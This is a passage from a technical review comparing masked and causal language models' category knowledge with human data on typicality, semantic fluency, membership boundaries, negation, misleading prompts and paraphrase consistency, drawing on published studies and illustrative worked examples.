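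Weir and colleagues then reversed the task and had the models list properties, with prompts such as "Everyone knows that a bear has ____". People's most common answers for bears were fur, claws, teeth, cubs and paws, while RoBERTa-large's were teeth, claws, eyes, ears and horns. RoBERTa-large was again the best model overall, with a mean average precision of 0.50 for what things are made of and 0.46 for "is a", but only 0.19 for "is". BERT often gave stock answers, and both sizes predicted that nearly everything is made of wood, with BERT-base ranking "wood" first for socks. The models' rankings of the correct properties correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.39 at most.

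The models identify bears from their properties better than they list the properties of bears, but a low score for listing is weak evidence of missing knowledge. Listing requires choosing among many true answers, and people choose the ones that set a thing apart. Few would mention that bears have eyes and ears. People also answered a direct question, whereas the prompt "a bear has" can continue with "arrived". Weir and colleagues added "Everyone knows that" to steer the models towards general properties. Without it, RoBERTa-large's score on the "has" prompts fell by nearly 0.3, while scores on "is a" rose by 0.06 on average.

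Association is well suited to recognizing a concept. "Fur", "claws" and "woods" tend to appear near "bear", and a model could add up these links without interpreting the sentence. The results for "tiger" fit this explanation. RoBERTa-large ranked "tiger" first when given five properties, but switched to "cat" when given ten, two of which contained the word "cat". The extra properties made the answer worse even though they were all meant to describe tigers.

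### Naming one member after another

Psychologists study memory with the semantic fluency task, in which a person names as many members of a category as possible. People tend to start with familiar examples and to name similar ones together, such as "cat" and "dog". In 2022, Sundaresan, Hsu and Zhang, in *Eliciting Complex Relational Knowledge from Masked Language Models*, adapted the task to BERT-base and RoBERTa-large:

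1. Give the model "An example of [category] is a ____" and draw a word at random from its 30 likeliest completions, with likelier words having a better chance.
2. Add the answer to the sentence and ask for another. After three answers the prompt might be "Examples of an electronic device are ____, phone, laptop, and watch."
3. Continue until the list is as long as one that a person wrote, leaving out repeats, the category's own name and words that are not nouns.

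They compared the results with lists from 197 people, who named up to 20 fruits, types of car and weather phenomena. They also made lists with GloVe by picking words similar to those already on the list. Like word2vec, GloVe gives each word one fixed vector. "Overlap" in the table runs from 0 to 1 and gives common words more weight. "Order" is the correlation between how often one word follows another in people's lists and in the model's.

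| Method | Measure | Fruit | Types of car | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Overlap | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa-large | Overlap | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GloVe | Overlap | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| BERT-base | Order | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa-large | Order | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| GloVe | Order | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

RoBERTa-large's lists resemble people's both in which fruits they name and in what order. GloVe did as well on which fruits to name but much worse on their order, so reading the list as it grows seems to give a model something that fixed word vectors lack. The overlap measure is generous, however, because it counts a word as shared even if nearly everyone named it and only one of the model's lists includes it. Sundaresan and colleagues take RoBERTa's lead over BERT as support for its training method, but they compared the large version of RoBERTa with the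 small version of BERT, so size could explain the difference.

Sundaresan and colleagues also showed 146 people pairs of lists and asked them to pick the one from RoBERTa. The judges were wrong 44.8% of the time for fruit, 45.3% for cars and 56.7% for weather. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so each of these rates is well away from 50%. The judges were slightly better than chance at spotting the machine's fruits and cars, but for weather they more often took the machine's list for the human one. Sundaresan and colleagues call the lists nearly indistinguishable, but these opposite results offset each other in the combined error rate, which is not significantly different from guessing.

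Newer models are not necessarily closer to people. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared animal lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a separate network to measure how similar the animals were in meaning. People made bigger and less predictable jumps from one animal to the next, and their lists covered a wider range. At some of the eight temperatures tested (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among likely words), a model matched people on one measure, but no temperature made a model match them on all three. These measures differ from the earlier study's, so the results don't mean that RoBERTa is more humanlike than GPT-4o. Part of the variety in RoBERTa's lists also came from the rule of drawing at random from 30 words.

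### The same answer by different routes

If a model's completions agree with people's, a researcher can use them to predict which words people will think of, but the agreement doesn't show how the model arrives at those words. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, examined that process in RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, using the same 3,085 sentences as Jacobs and Grobol. They converted the internal vectors at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and tracked the probabilities of the words people had given from layer to layer.

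All three models matched people best at the final layer. Pythia raised the probability of people's answers gradually from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 and RoBERTa that probability changed sharply at the end. On another set of sentences, RoBERTa's middle layers mostly favored rare strings of characters and punctuation before the last layers returned to words. Although GPT-2 and Pythia differed in how their probabilities changed across layers, their final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92.

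RoBERTa matched people less well than the two causal models did. Masked training may not be the reason, because the three models also differ in their training text and design. The test also put RoBERTa's blank at the end of an unfinished sentence, which is not quite how it was trained. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues warn against choosing a model of the human mind by how strongly it correlates with people's responses, and their warning applies to categories too.

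## Typicality and category boundaries

A penguin is an atypical bird but certainly a bird, while people disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. A researcher who reads the probability of "bird" or "fruit" from a completion has only one number as evidence about both typicality and membership.

### Good examples and doubtful members

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) uses Eleanor Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings as its human data. In Rosch's study, 209 native English speakers scored each item from 1 (the best examples) to 7 (the worst). The list has 565 items in ten categories: furniture, tools, toys, weapons, sports, vegetables, clothing, birds, fruit and vehicles. Participants rated canaries as better examples of birds than emus, and chairs as better examples of furniture than vases. People are also quicker to confirm that an item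 belongs to a category when it is a typical member.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had people judge whether items belonged to categories, then repeat the test a few weeks later. They recorded how many people disagreed with the majority and how many changed their own answers. People often contradicted themselves on borderline items such as the tomato, so the uncertainty isn't only a matter of different people using "fruit" differently.

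Judgments of typicality and membership are closely related. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed the 1978 data and found that the probability of people judging an item to be a member followed a threshold curve. Nearly everyone accepts items above a certain typicality and rejects items far below it, and people are divided in between. Some items didn't fit the curve, partly because unfamiliarity and associations unrelated to membership had affected the typicality ratings. Both can also affect a language model's probabilities. Hampton's *Typicality, graded membership, and vagueness* (2007) argues that similarity to a prototype, or ideal example, can explain both judgments. On this view, a penguin is far from the bird prototype but still well above the membership threshold.

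Typicality lists can include items that don't belong to the category. One of Rosch's earlier lists includes "bat" as an atypical bird. A model that ranks bats below robins matches those ratings, but it may only have learned that bats aren't birds.

### Ratings and the probability of the category

For each of the 565 items, Misra and colleagues measured the log-probability that masked and causal models gave the category word in a sentence such as "A robin is a bird". They then compared these scores with Rosch's typicality ratings. The rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.41, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Larger models mostly had higher correlations, except in the ALBERT family of masked models.

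They also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. "A robin is a bird" is five words long, so the model can score well if that sentence appears in Wikipedia. Its correlation was the lowest, but close to those of several smaller networks. Memory for short phrases may therefore be enough to explain much of the agreement with people.

Newer results for causal models are mixed on this point. Jacobs and Grobol found that Pythia's next-word probabilities correlated with 5-gram scores about as strongly as the best model's probabilities correlated with people's answers. But people's answers correlated only weakly with the 5-gram scores, so counts of short word sequences probably don't explain all of a model's agreement with people.

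A correlation of 0.41 is also closer to human agreement than it looks. Renner and colleagues compared Rosch's ratings with British ones from 2005. Across the seven categories in both sets, the average correlation was 0.66 for younger British adults and 0.57 for older ones. For vegetables, it was only 0.33 and 0.23. The two British groups' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.86, so the country, the decade and the way the question was asked probably all matter.

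Pooling the categories may also have lowered the models' scores. "Clothing" is ungrammatical after "a", so its probability should be low for all garments, whether typical or not, and a pooled ranking would place even the most typical clothes below many atypical birds. When Renner and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base one category at a time, the correlation averaged 0.40, ranging from 0.10 for tools to 0.68 for vehicles.

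### From robins to all birds

Typicality also affects how people generalize. People who learn that robins have an unfamiliar property are more willing to believe that all birds have it than people who learn the same thing about penguins. Misra and colleagues adapted this for language models, using invented words so that no model could have read the answer. They gave the model "Robins can dax" and measured the log-probability of "All birds can dax" as the next sentence. They did this for 12,180 pairs of sentences.

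A high score could have causes that have nothing to do with generalizing from robins to birds:

- The second sentence repeats "can dax", and models tend to repeat what they have just read. To measure this, Misra and colleagues changed the category, as in "All fruits can dax".
- The model might react to the words in the first sentence without using their order. To measure this, they shuffled the first sentence ten times and averaged the scores.

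These two controls accounted for 43% of the variance in the original scores. Misra and colleagues used regression to remove their influence:

S′ = S − b₁R − b₂W

where S is the original score, R is the score with the wrong category, W is the score with shuffled words, and b₁ and b₂ are the fitted weights. The adjusted scores correlated with Rosch's ratings at 0.27 to 0.45. Causal models did slightly better than masked models of similar size, and larger models had almost no advantage. The 5-gram model cannot explain this result, because the first sentence is too far back to affect its predictions.

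Association could still explain the result. If "robins" makes "birds" more likely than "emus" does, the second sentence will score higher after robins even if the model infers nothing about daxing. The shuffled sentences contain the same association, so they should have controlled for it. But their overall fitted weight was −0.04, compared with 0.68 for the wrong-category score, so subtracting their scores changed almost nothing. The two controls probably overlap because both include the repeated "can dax", and when controls overlap, a regression can give one of them nearly all the weight.

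### Hiding the member instead

Renner and colleagues reversed the question by hiding the category member, as in "A ____ is a bird", and measuring the model's probability for "robin". They consider this closer to how people are asked. The table shows average correlations within categories, all for BERT-base or simple comparison methods.

| Score for "robin" as a bird | Younger British adults (2005) | Rosch (1975) |
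|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bird", with the category hidden | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "robin", with the member hidden | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How often "robin" occurs in text | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Similarity of word2vec vectors | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Similarity of BERT's vectors, grouped by use | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Closeness in WordNet, adjusted for word frequency | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Neither hiding the category nor hiding the member is better on both sets of ratings. When the category is hidden, the model scores the same word, "bird", for every member, so the commonness of the member's name matters less. When the member is hidden, the model scores different names against each other, which favors common names.

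Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bird" has a probability of 0.04 after "A robin is a" and 0.02 after "A chicken is a". The robin then scores higher when the category word is masked. But if "chicken" is five times as common as "robin" in such sentences, then by Bayes' rule it is 2.5 times as likely as "robin" to fill the blank in "A ____ is a bird" (5 × 0.02/0.04). A masked model's probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule exactly, but the tendency should be the same.

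Word frequency predicts the British ratings fairly well and Rosch's hardly at all. Hiding the member works better than hiding the category for the British ratings, but worse for Rosch's. Renner and colleagues attribute the difference to how each study collected its ratings. A researcher who reported only the direction that worked better on one set could draw the wrong conclusion about BERT.

WordNet does surprisingly well given that it records category membership, not typicality. Adding word frequencies helps, and it may also help that some listed items are doubtful members, which WordNet can place far from the category. Combining WordNet with BERT's grouped vectors raised the correlations to 0.55 and 0.53.

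### Effects that depend on the category

A result from one trained network might be peculiar to that network. To address this, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, made 50 variants of each model. They switched off a different random set of neurons in each variant, at a recommended rate of 10%, and kept the same neurons off throughout the test. They then repeated Misra and colleagues' first experiment.

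The typicality effect survived in nearly every category, but the overall correlations were lower than for the original models. Roberts and colleagues conclude that single models overstate such effects. That may be too strong, because they analysed the variants' answers without averaging them. Switching off neurons adds noise, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying effect is just as large. The variants also share their training, so 50 of them are much weaker evidence than 50 independently trained networks would be.

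Their comparison between categories is more informative. For BERT, typicality effects were stronger in categories whose members appeared often in the training text. Strong effects tended to occur only in categories whose members averaged at least 80,000 occurrences. The correlation between frequency and the strength of the effect was 0.7 across all ten categories and 0.98 when "tool" and "toy" were excluded.

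Roberts and colleagues got the correlation of 0.98 from eight categories, after removing the two that didn't fit, so 0.7 is the safer figure. They suspect that "tool" and "toy" are exceptions because people don't normally classify the items at that level. A simpler possible explanation is that almost anything can be a toy, so the text contains less information about which toys are typical. The two categories also had the lowest correlations when Renner and colleagues tested BERT-base on Rosch's ratings, so switching off neurons doesn't seem to be what makes them exceptions.

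The effect seems to depend on how much text about the category as a whole BERT was trained on. The frequency of individual members does not explain it, since Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between a member's frequency and its typicality.

In masked models, the variants also disagreed more about atypical members, relative to the average probability. This resembles people's hesitation over poor examples, but causal models showed the reverse pattern. Roberts and colleagues speculate that people rarely write sentences as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird", though they could not test this.

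### Properties of all members or only some

Typical members have the properties that people expect of a category, so it also matters whether a model can distinguish properties of all members from properties of only some. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (Apidianaki and Garí Soler, 2021) tested this with properties that people had listed for everyday things. In an earlier study, three native speakers had chosen "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all" to describe how many of each thing had a given property. For example, all three might say that all bananas are healthy, while one said that most apples are red and two said that some are.

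Apidianaki and Garí Soler masked the quantifier in sentences such as "____ bananas are healthy". They used 788 properties that hold for all or most members of a category and 808 that hold for fewer. If BERT had learned the difference, "all" should rank higher in the first group and "some" in the second. For BERT-large, the mean reciprocal rank of "all" was 0.220 in the first group and 0.221 in the second. "Some" scored higher in the first group, where it was the wrong answer, than in the second (0.201 against 0.166).

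BERT's usual first choice was "the", with an average probability of 0.63, which left little probability for any quantifier. Its ranking of the quantifiers largely matched how common they are in English. The results may therefore reflect how people usually begin sentences more than what BERT knows about things like bananas. BERT did better when the blank was for the property. Given prompts such as "most balloons are ____", BERT-large had a listed property among its top ten completions for 56% of 509 nouns.

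Newer causal models do much better when a researcher asks them for a rating. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) has models judge how likely a member of a category is to have a given feature. Over 64 statements, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85, depending on the model. This shows that training on text can produce a fair sense of how common a feature is in a category, though it doesn't show that BERT had the same knowledge and couldn't express it.

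### Where a ranked list would draw the line

Even if completion probabilities correlated perfectly with typicality, they would not show where a category's boundary lies. A model ranks its whole vocabulary, and nothing in the ranking marks where the true completions end. "Bird" may have a low probability after some subject because the subject is not a bird, because it is an atypical bird, because the model has rarely seen the subject word, or because people seldom write such a sentence.

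When an item is rare among models' answers for a category, it may be because the models gave other examples more often, even if the item clearly belongs. In *The One-Word Census*, a 2026 comparison of 105 language models, oranges made up only 3 of 828 answers (0.4%) for "a fruit", compared with 14% of people's first answers, though an orange is clearly a fruit. Tomatoes made up 0.2% of the models' answers for "a vegetable", while 11% of people named them first. That low figure alone therefore doesn't show that the models treat tomatoes as fruit.

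Comparing two categories for the same subject removes some of the ambiguity, because a rare subject or an awkward sentence should lower both probabilities. The next table uses invented probabilities for "A tomato is a ____" and similar sentences. The last column divides the odds of "fruit" over "vegetable" by 3, assuming "fruit" is three times as likely when the subject is hidden.

| Subject | "fruit" | "vegetable" | Odds of "fruit" to "vegetable" | Odds after prior correction |
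|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.20 | 0.002 | 100 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| Tomato | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Carrot | 0.004 | 0.08 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 60 |
| Orange | 0.0236 | 0.0038 | 6.2 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Hammer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

The odds put the apple and the carrot on opposite sides and the tomato in between, as they should. But the correction moves the tomato to the other side. Even odds are therefore not a natural boundary, because a borderline item's side depends on whether the researcher applies the correction.

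The hammer also has even odds between "fruit" and "vegetable", though it is neither. To exclude it, the researcher needs a minimum probability, and must again decide where to put the cut-off. Using odds also treats the categories as alternatives, although a tomato can be a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook.

"Orange" causes a different problem because it is also a color. Suppose that the fruit reading alone would give the same probabilities as for the apple, and that the color reading gives "fruit" and "vegetable" 0.004 each. If the model's prediction is 10% the fruit reading and 90% the color reading, the results are those in the table:

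- "fruit": 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0236
- "vegetable": 0.1 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0038

The orange now looks far closer to the boundary than the apple. Its probability for "fruit" is even lower than the tomato's, so any cut-off that includes the orange also includes the tomato. Renner and colleagues reduced this interference between a word's uses by grouping each word's internal vectors by use and comparing the closest groups for the member and the category. This raised the correlation with Rosch's ratings to 0.39, from 0.30 when all uses of a word were averaged.

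A researcher could set the cut-off with people's answers instead. With a score s for each item, such as the logarithm of the odds, a standard curve for the chance that a person says "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bs)))

The researcher would fit a and b to the membership judgments for some categories and test the curve on others. If the curve predicted the judgments for those other categories, the scores would contain usable information about the boundary, although people's judgments would still define it.

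No probability cut-off can separate members of a category from non-members if some non-members score higher than some members, as when "bird" is more likely after "A bat is a" than after "A penguin is a". *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models do not reliably give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. A word's typicality and its relatedness to the rest of the sentence both affect the result. Bats have wings and fly, so their relatedness to birds could similarly make "bird" more likely after "A bat is a".

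### Few direct tests

No published tests seem to compare a masked model's completions with people's yes-or-no judgments of borderline category members, or to use hedges such as "technically" in "A penguin is technically a ____". The available studies address only closely related questions.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used Rosch's data and the 1978 membership data to test more than 40 models, including BERT and RoBERTa. They grouped the items by the similarity of the models' internal vectors and found that the groups matched human categories well above chance. BERT-large did as well as some models a hundred times its size. They describe the match as broad agreement on category boundaries, but their method puts every item in exactly one group, so it can't represent borderline members. The models did worse on typicality. BERT-large's correlations with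 people's ratings were between 0.25 and 0.38, and RoBERTa-large's were close to zero.

*Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) comes closest to testing vagueness, using words for temperature. The study used a version of RoBERTa-large further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Misra and Rayz gave the model statements such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and measured the probability it gave that "It is warm in the living room" follows. At 70 degrees, the scores were 0.93 for "cool", 0.90 for "warm" and 0.71 for "hot", but only 0.002 for "cold".

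The scores changed gradually with temperature, and those for "hot" were roughly the square of those for "warm". Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, proposed that "very" squares an item's degree of membership. By that rule, "hot" behaved roughly like "very warm". But the results were noisy, and at 50 degrees Celsius the model scored "cold" higher than "hot".

Misra and Rayz caution that their scores are not degrees of membership. The model had also learned from labeled examples of inference, so its gradual scores may come partly from that training. Temperature is also an easier case than fruit, because temperatures already have a numerical order.

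## What happens when the sentence is changed

Changing the sentence helps distinguish a learned category relation from mere association. A model that uses the relation should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording changes. A model that relies on association could fail either test.

| Change | Example | What a model that uses the relation should do |
|---|---|---|
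| Negation | A robin is not a ____ | Rank "bird" lower |
| Misleading word | Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ____ | Keep "dog" |
| Plural | Robins are ____ | Keep the category |
| No relation | robin ____ | Do much worse |
| No subject | A ____ is a ____ | Lose its reason to prefer "bird" |
| Paraphrase | A robin is a kind of ____ | Keep the category |
| New member | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug ____ | Give the wug a robin's properties |

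### Adding "not"

Ettinger built 72 short sentences from the 18 nouns of the 1983 brain-response experiment. Each noun appears with its own category and with a wrong one, both with and without "not". Without "not", both sizes of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every case. With "not", they never did. For example, both gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

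The 0% score is a little harsh, because people usually deny things that someone might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish", and hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree. A network trained to predict text is therefore unlikely to learn to give "tree" a high probability, even though it makes the sentence true. BERT-large's open list for "A daisy is not a" (daisy, rose, flower, lily, cherry) does include some true answers. But "daisy" ranks first and "flower" third, the same as without "not", and the rarity of such denials doesn't explain why the model's top answer is "A daisy is not a daisy".

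Ettinger also tested BERT on 16 contexts from a later brain-response study. The study contrasted sentences people might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very difficult/easy", with ones they probably wouldn't, such as "Vitamins and proteins are (not) very good/bad". The table shows how often BERT preferred the true ending.

| Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
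| Natural, without "not" | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, with "not" | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, without "not" | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, with "not" | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage seems to come from only eight pairs. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences are more like BERT's training text. The two examples suggest how that might work. The true ending is "not very easy" in the first and "not very bad" in the second, and "not very easy" is a much more ordinary phrase. A model that tends to put favorable adjectives after "not very" would get the first example right and the second wrong without understanding either. These sentences also don't test category membership.

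In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested negation on a larger scale by inserting "not" or a similar word into the LAMA prompts. BERT-large gave "dog" a probability of about 90% for "A beagle is a type of ____" and about 82% for "A beagle is not a type of ____".

They conclude that the models poorly distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. However, on the everyday facts that include the beagle, adding "not" left BERT-large's top-ranked word unchanged in only 31% of cases. The full ranking is better evidence for their conclusion, because its average correlation with the ranking for the sentence without "not" was 0.89. For most kinds of fact, adding "not" changed the ranking less than changing the subject did, for example from Einstein to Newton.

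Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language, with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". It learned about 90% of the training sentences but got only 20% of new ones right, whether or not they contained "not". After further training to label sentences true or false, it got all the new ones right. They take this as a sign that negation is hard to learn from prediction alone, but the experiment shows poor generalization overall, not a special problem with negation.

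### The comparison with early brain responses

Ettinger chose the robin sentences because people's brains also seem to ignore the "not" in them. The N400 is an electrical response measured at the scalp about 400 milliseconds into processing a word, and it reflects how expected the word is. By this measure, people in the 1983 experiment expected "bird" more than "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". One could defend BERT by replying that people make the same mistake.

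This reply works only for the first moments of reading. The N400 can differ from the answers people give when they have time to think, and Ettinger treats those answers as the best standard for human prediction. Research on negation suggests that people first retrieve the meaning of the sentence without the negation, then use it to decide what to exclude. BERT's completion is its final output, with no later stage to correct it. The resemblance is interesting for theories of reading, but it doesn't make "A robin is not a bird" evidence of knowledge.

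### Negation in newer models

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight causal models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, by comparing two possible answers to prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ____". The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation and 45% to 58% of the time with it, when guessing would give 50%.

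They also measured whether the negation moved the odds in the right direction, and it did in 95% to 98% of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bird" is 50 times as likely as "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a" and twice as likely after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The model responded strongly to "cannot", but it still answers "bird", so its accuracy is zero. BERT could have shifted in this way and still scored 0% in Ettinger's test. Zhou and colleagues cite later studies in which some masked models responded to negation when given enough context.

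In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues put whole questions to eight models, including two commercial ones. They first asked plain questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and kept those the model answered correctly. Then they negated these questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%, and the range across all eight models was 37% to 71%. When the models did change their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

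These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and the question is odd enough that a person might take "not" for a typing error and answer "Madrid". But the result matters for interpreting BERT, because every model in the comparison had just shown that it knew the answer. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Failing a negation test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the category, and better evidence that it doesn't reliably use "not".

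### Misleading words before the prompt

Kassner and Schütze's second test puts one distracting word in front of each question, as in "Talk? Birds can ____", which BERT-large completes with "talk". They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly without the distracting word, so the table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell from 100%.

| Inserted word | 146 everyday facts | 7,034 database facts |
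|---|---|---|
| A random wrong answer | 52.1 | 22.1 |
| The right answer to a similar question | 59.6 | 48.3 |
| A wrong word that BERT itself had ranked highly | 82.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 70.6 | 41.2 |

The third row is close to a worst case, because it uses the wrong answers that BERT already rated most probable. Raising the probability of a word that has just appeared is also a reasonable way to predict text, because text often repeats words. The result in the first row is harder to defend, since even a random word made BERT lose half of its correct answers on everyday facts. Some of the replacements may have been true (birds can sing as well as fly) but would still have counted as wrong because they didn't match the answer key.

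Adding "Pigeon?" before "A beagle is a type of ____" lowers BERT's probability for "dog" from about 90% to 27%. "Dog" still ranks first, but "pigeon" has 25% and "bird" has 11%. Copying can explain "pigeon" but not "bird", which was not in the prompt. BERT seems to give "bird" some probability because it is the pigeon's category, as we would expect if the predicted category depends on whichever animal words are nearby.

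### From one robin to several

Ravichander and colleagues made a much smaller change, turning "A robin is a ____" into "Robins are ____" for all 576 of their nouns. They had BERT choose among the plurals of the same nine categories, and accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.1%. BERT was right in both forms for 36.6% of the nouns, only in the singular for 30.9%, only in the plural for 7.4%, and in neither for 25%.

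If BERT's success on the singular and plural forms were independent, it would get about 30% of the nouns right in both (0.675 × 0.441). The actual figure is only 7 points higher. Word2vec, which doesn't use the sentence, is less accurate than BERT on the singulars but more consistent: it got 54.7% of the plurals right and 43.8% of the nouns right in both forms.

Tokenization doesn't seem to be the problem for the category words, though plurals are often several tokens and BERT can put only one in a blank. "Birds", "insects", "fish", "vehicles", "buildings", "trees" and "flowers" all appear among BERT's published answers to these prompts, so each must be a single token. "Tools" and "vegetables" are common enough that they probably are too.

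The objection is stronger for the subject nouns, since a rare plural like "penknives" may break into less familiar pieces than "penknife" does. But "cars" is a common word, and BERT's first choice after "cars are" was "trees". On Ettinger's 18 familiar nouns, BERT's accuracy still fell from 100% with singulars to 77.8% with plurals, while word2vec got every plural right.

I would expect the phrasing to matter more than the tokens. 

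The word after "Robins are" is usually an adjective or a verb, as in "Robins are common", so all nine nouns are unlikely and their order may depend mostly on how common each noun is. "Fish" and "trees" do rank high for subjects as different as cars and aircraft. Removing the verb also supports this explanation. Cutting the singular prompt down to "robin ____" lowers accuracy from 67.5% to 30.6%, while the same cut in the plural lowers it by only about 4 points, to 39.8%. BERT apparently gets very little information from "are" about what kind of word should follow.

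This makes the plural test a poor measure of how many facts BERT has stored. The test is still evidence against BERT applying a general rule, because a person choosing from nine categories would not decide that cars are trees.

Ravichander and colleagues added a third form for 186 nouns, hiding the noun in a sentence from Wikipedia. For example, they hid "awl" in a sentence about a surgeon making tiny fractures in bone, and the correct answer was "tool". BERT did well on this form, with 73.7% correct, but it was right in all three forms for only 33.3% of the nouns. Always giving the most common category would score 31.7%. The third form is a questionable consistency check, however, because the hidden noun isn't in BERT's input. The example sentence therefore tests whether BERT can predict what surgeons use rather than whether it can categorize an awl.

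### Taking out the subject

Removing "is a" shows how much BERT uses the relation, while removing the robin shows how much of the answer is fixed without the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, removed the subjects from prompts for the LAMA relations, leaving prompts such as "____ was born in ____", and read BERT-large's prediction for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the overall distribution of BERT's answers when the subjects were included.

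They also built a second dataset with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. BERT's predictions hardly changed to match. The five answers it predicted most often for each relation made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions. Its precision at 1 was 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on LAMA.

Some prompts score well only because the words they favour, whatever x is, are often correct in the dataset. When BERT had to say what something is an instance of, "x is a small y" scored 52.6% and "x is a y" scored 30.2%. Smallness has nothing to do with the relation, but "small" probably steers BERT towards words like "village". For where people worked, "x was born in y" scored nearly four times as high as "x used to work in y".

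Cao, Lin and colleagues call this "guided guessing" and conclude that masked models are not reliable stores of facts. But they understate how much the subject contributes. On the evenly balanced dataset, always giving the same answer would score about 1.7%, while BERT scores 16.5%, roughly ten times as high. The subject clearly matters, even if the prompt determines much of the answer. A study of categories should therefore run every prompt once with the subject hidden and report that result next to the real one.

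### Asking the same thing in other words

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is paraphrased. Their dataset, ParaRel, covers 38 relations with 328 prompts, including paraphrases such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ____" and "Seinfeld premiered on ____". They restricted BERT's choices to the possible answers for each relation and measured consistency on the 31 relations with only one correct answer per subject.

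Consistency is the share of paraphrase pairs that get the same answer, right or wrong. With n paraphrases there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This measure is strict. If seven of eight paraphrases get the same answer and one gets a different answer, 21 of the 28 pairs match, and consistency is 75%. If two differ from the rest and from each other, consistency is 54%.

| Model | Accuracy with LAMA's prompt | Consistency | Right on every paraphrase |
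|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The last row shows a program that ignores the subject. It is perfectly consistent, and it gets every paraphrase of a fact right more often than RoBERTa-large does, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy. BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right with at least one prompt (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). When given three wordings of a prompt about Adriaan Pauw's birthplace, BERT-large answered "Amsterdam", "Madagascar" and "Luxembourg", of which only "Amsterdam" was correct.

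Even small changes to a prompt can change the model's completion. BERT-large's consistency was 78.7% across pairs of prompts that had the same grammatical structure and key words and differed only in things like tense or word order.

Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities for paraphrases of the same prompt, while continuing its ordinary masked training. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts BERT got right on every paraphrase rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. But a model can also become consistent by ignoring the differences between subjects. When they left out the masked training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

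No one seems to have rerun ParaRel on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is a 2026 test by Kissling and colleagues, in which counting disagreements between ModernBERT's answers to five wordings greatly reduced its overconfidence. Newer masked models evidently still change their answers when the wording changes.

### Passing properties to a new animal

If a wug is a robin, and robins can fly, then a wug can fly. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tests whether models make this kind of inference, using invented words so that no model could have memorized the answer. It compares the probability of "can fly" after a sentence about a robin with its probability after the same sentence about a penguin. For masked models, it uses a version of the pseudo-log-likelihood.

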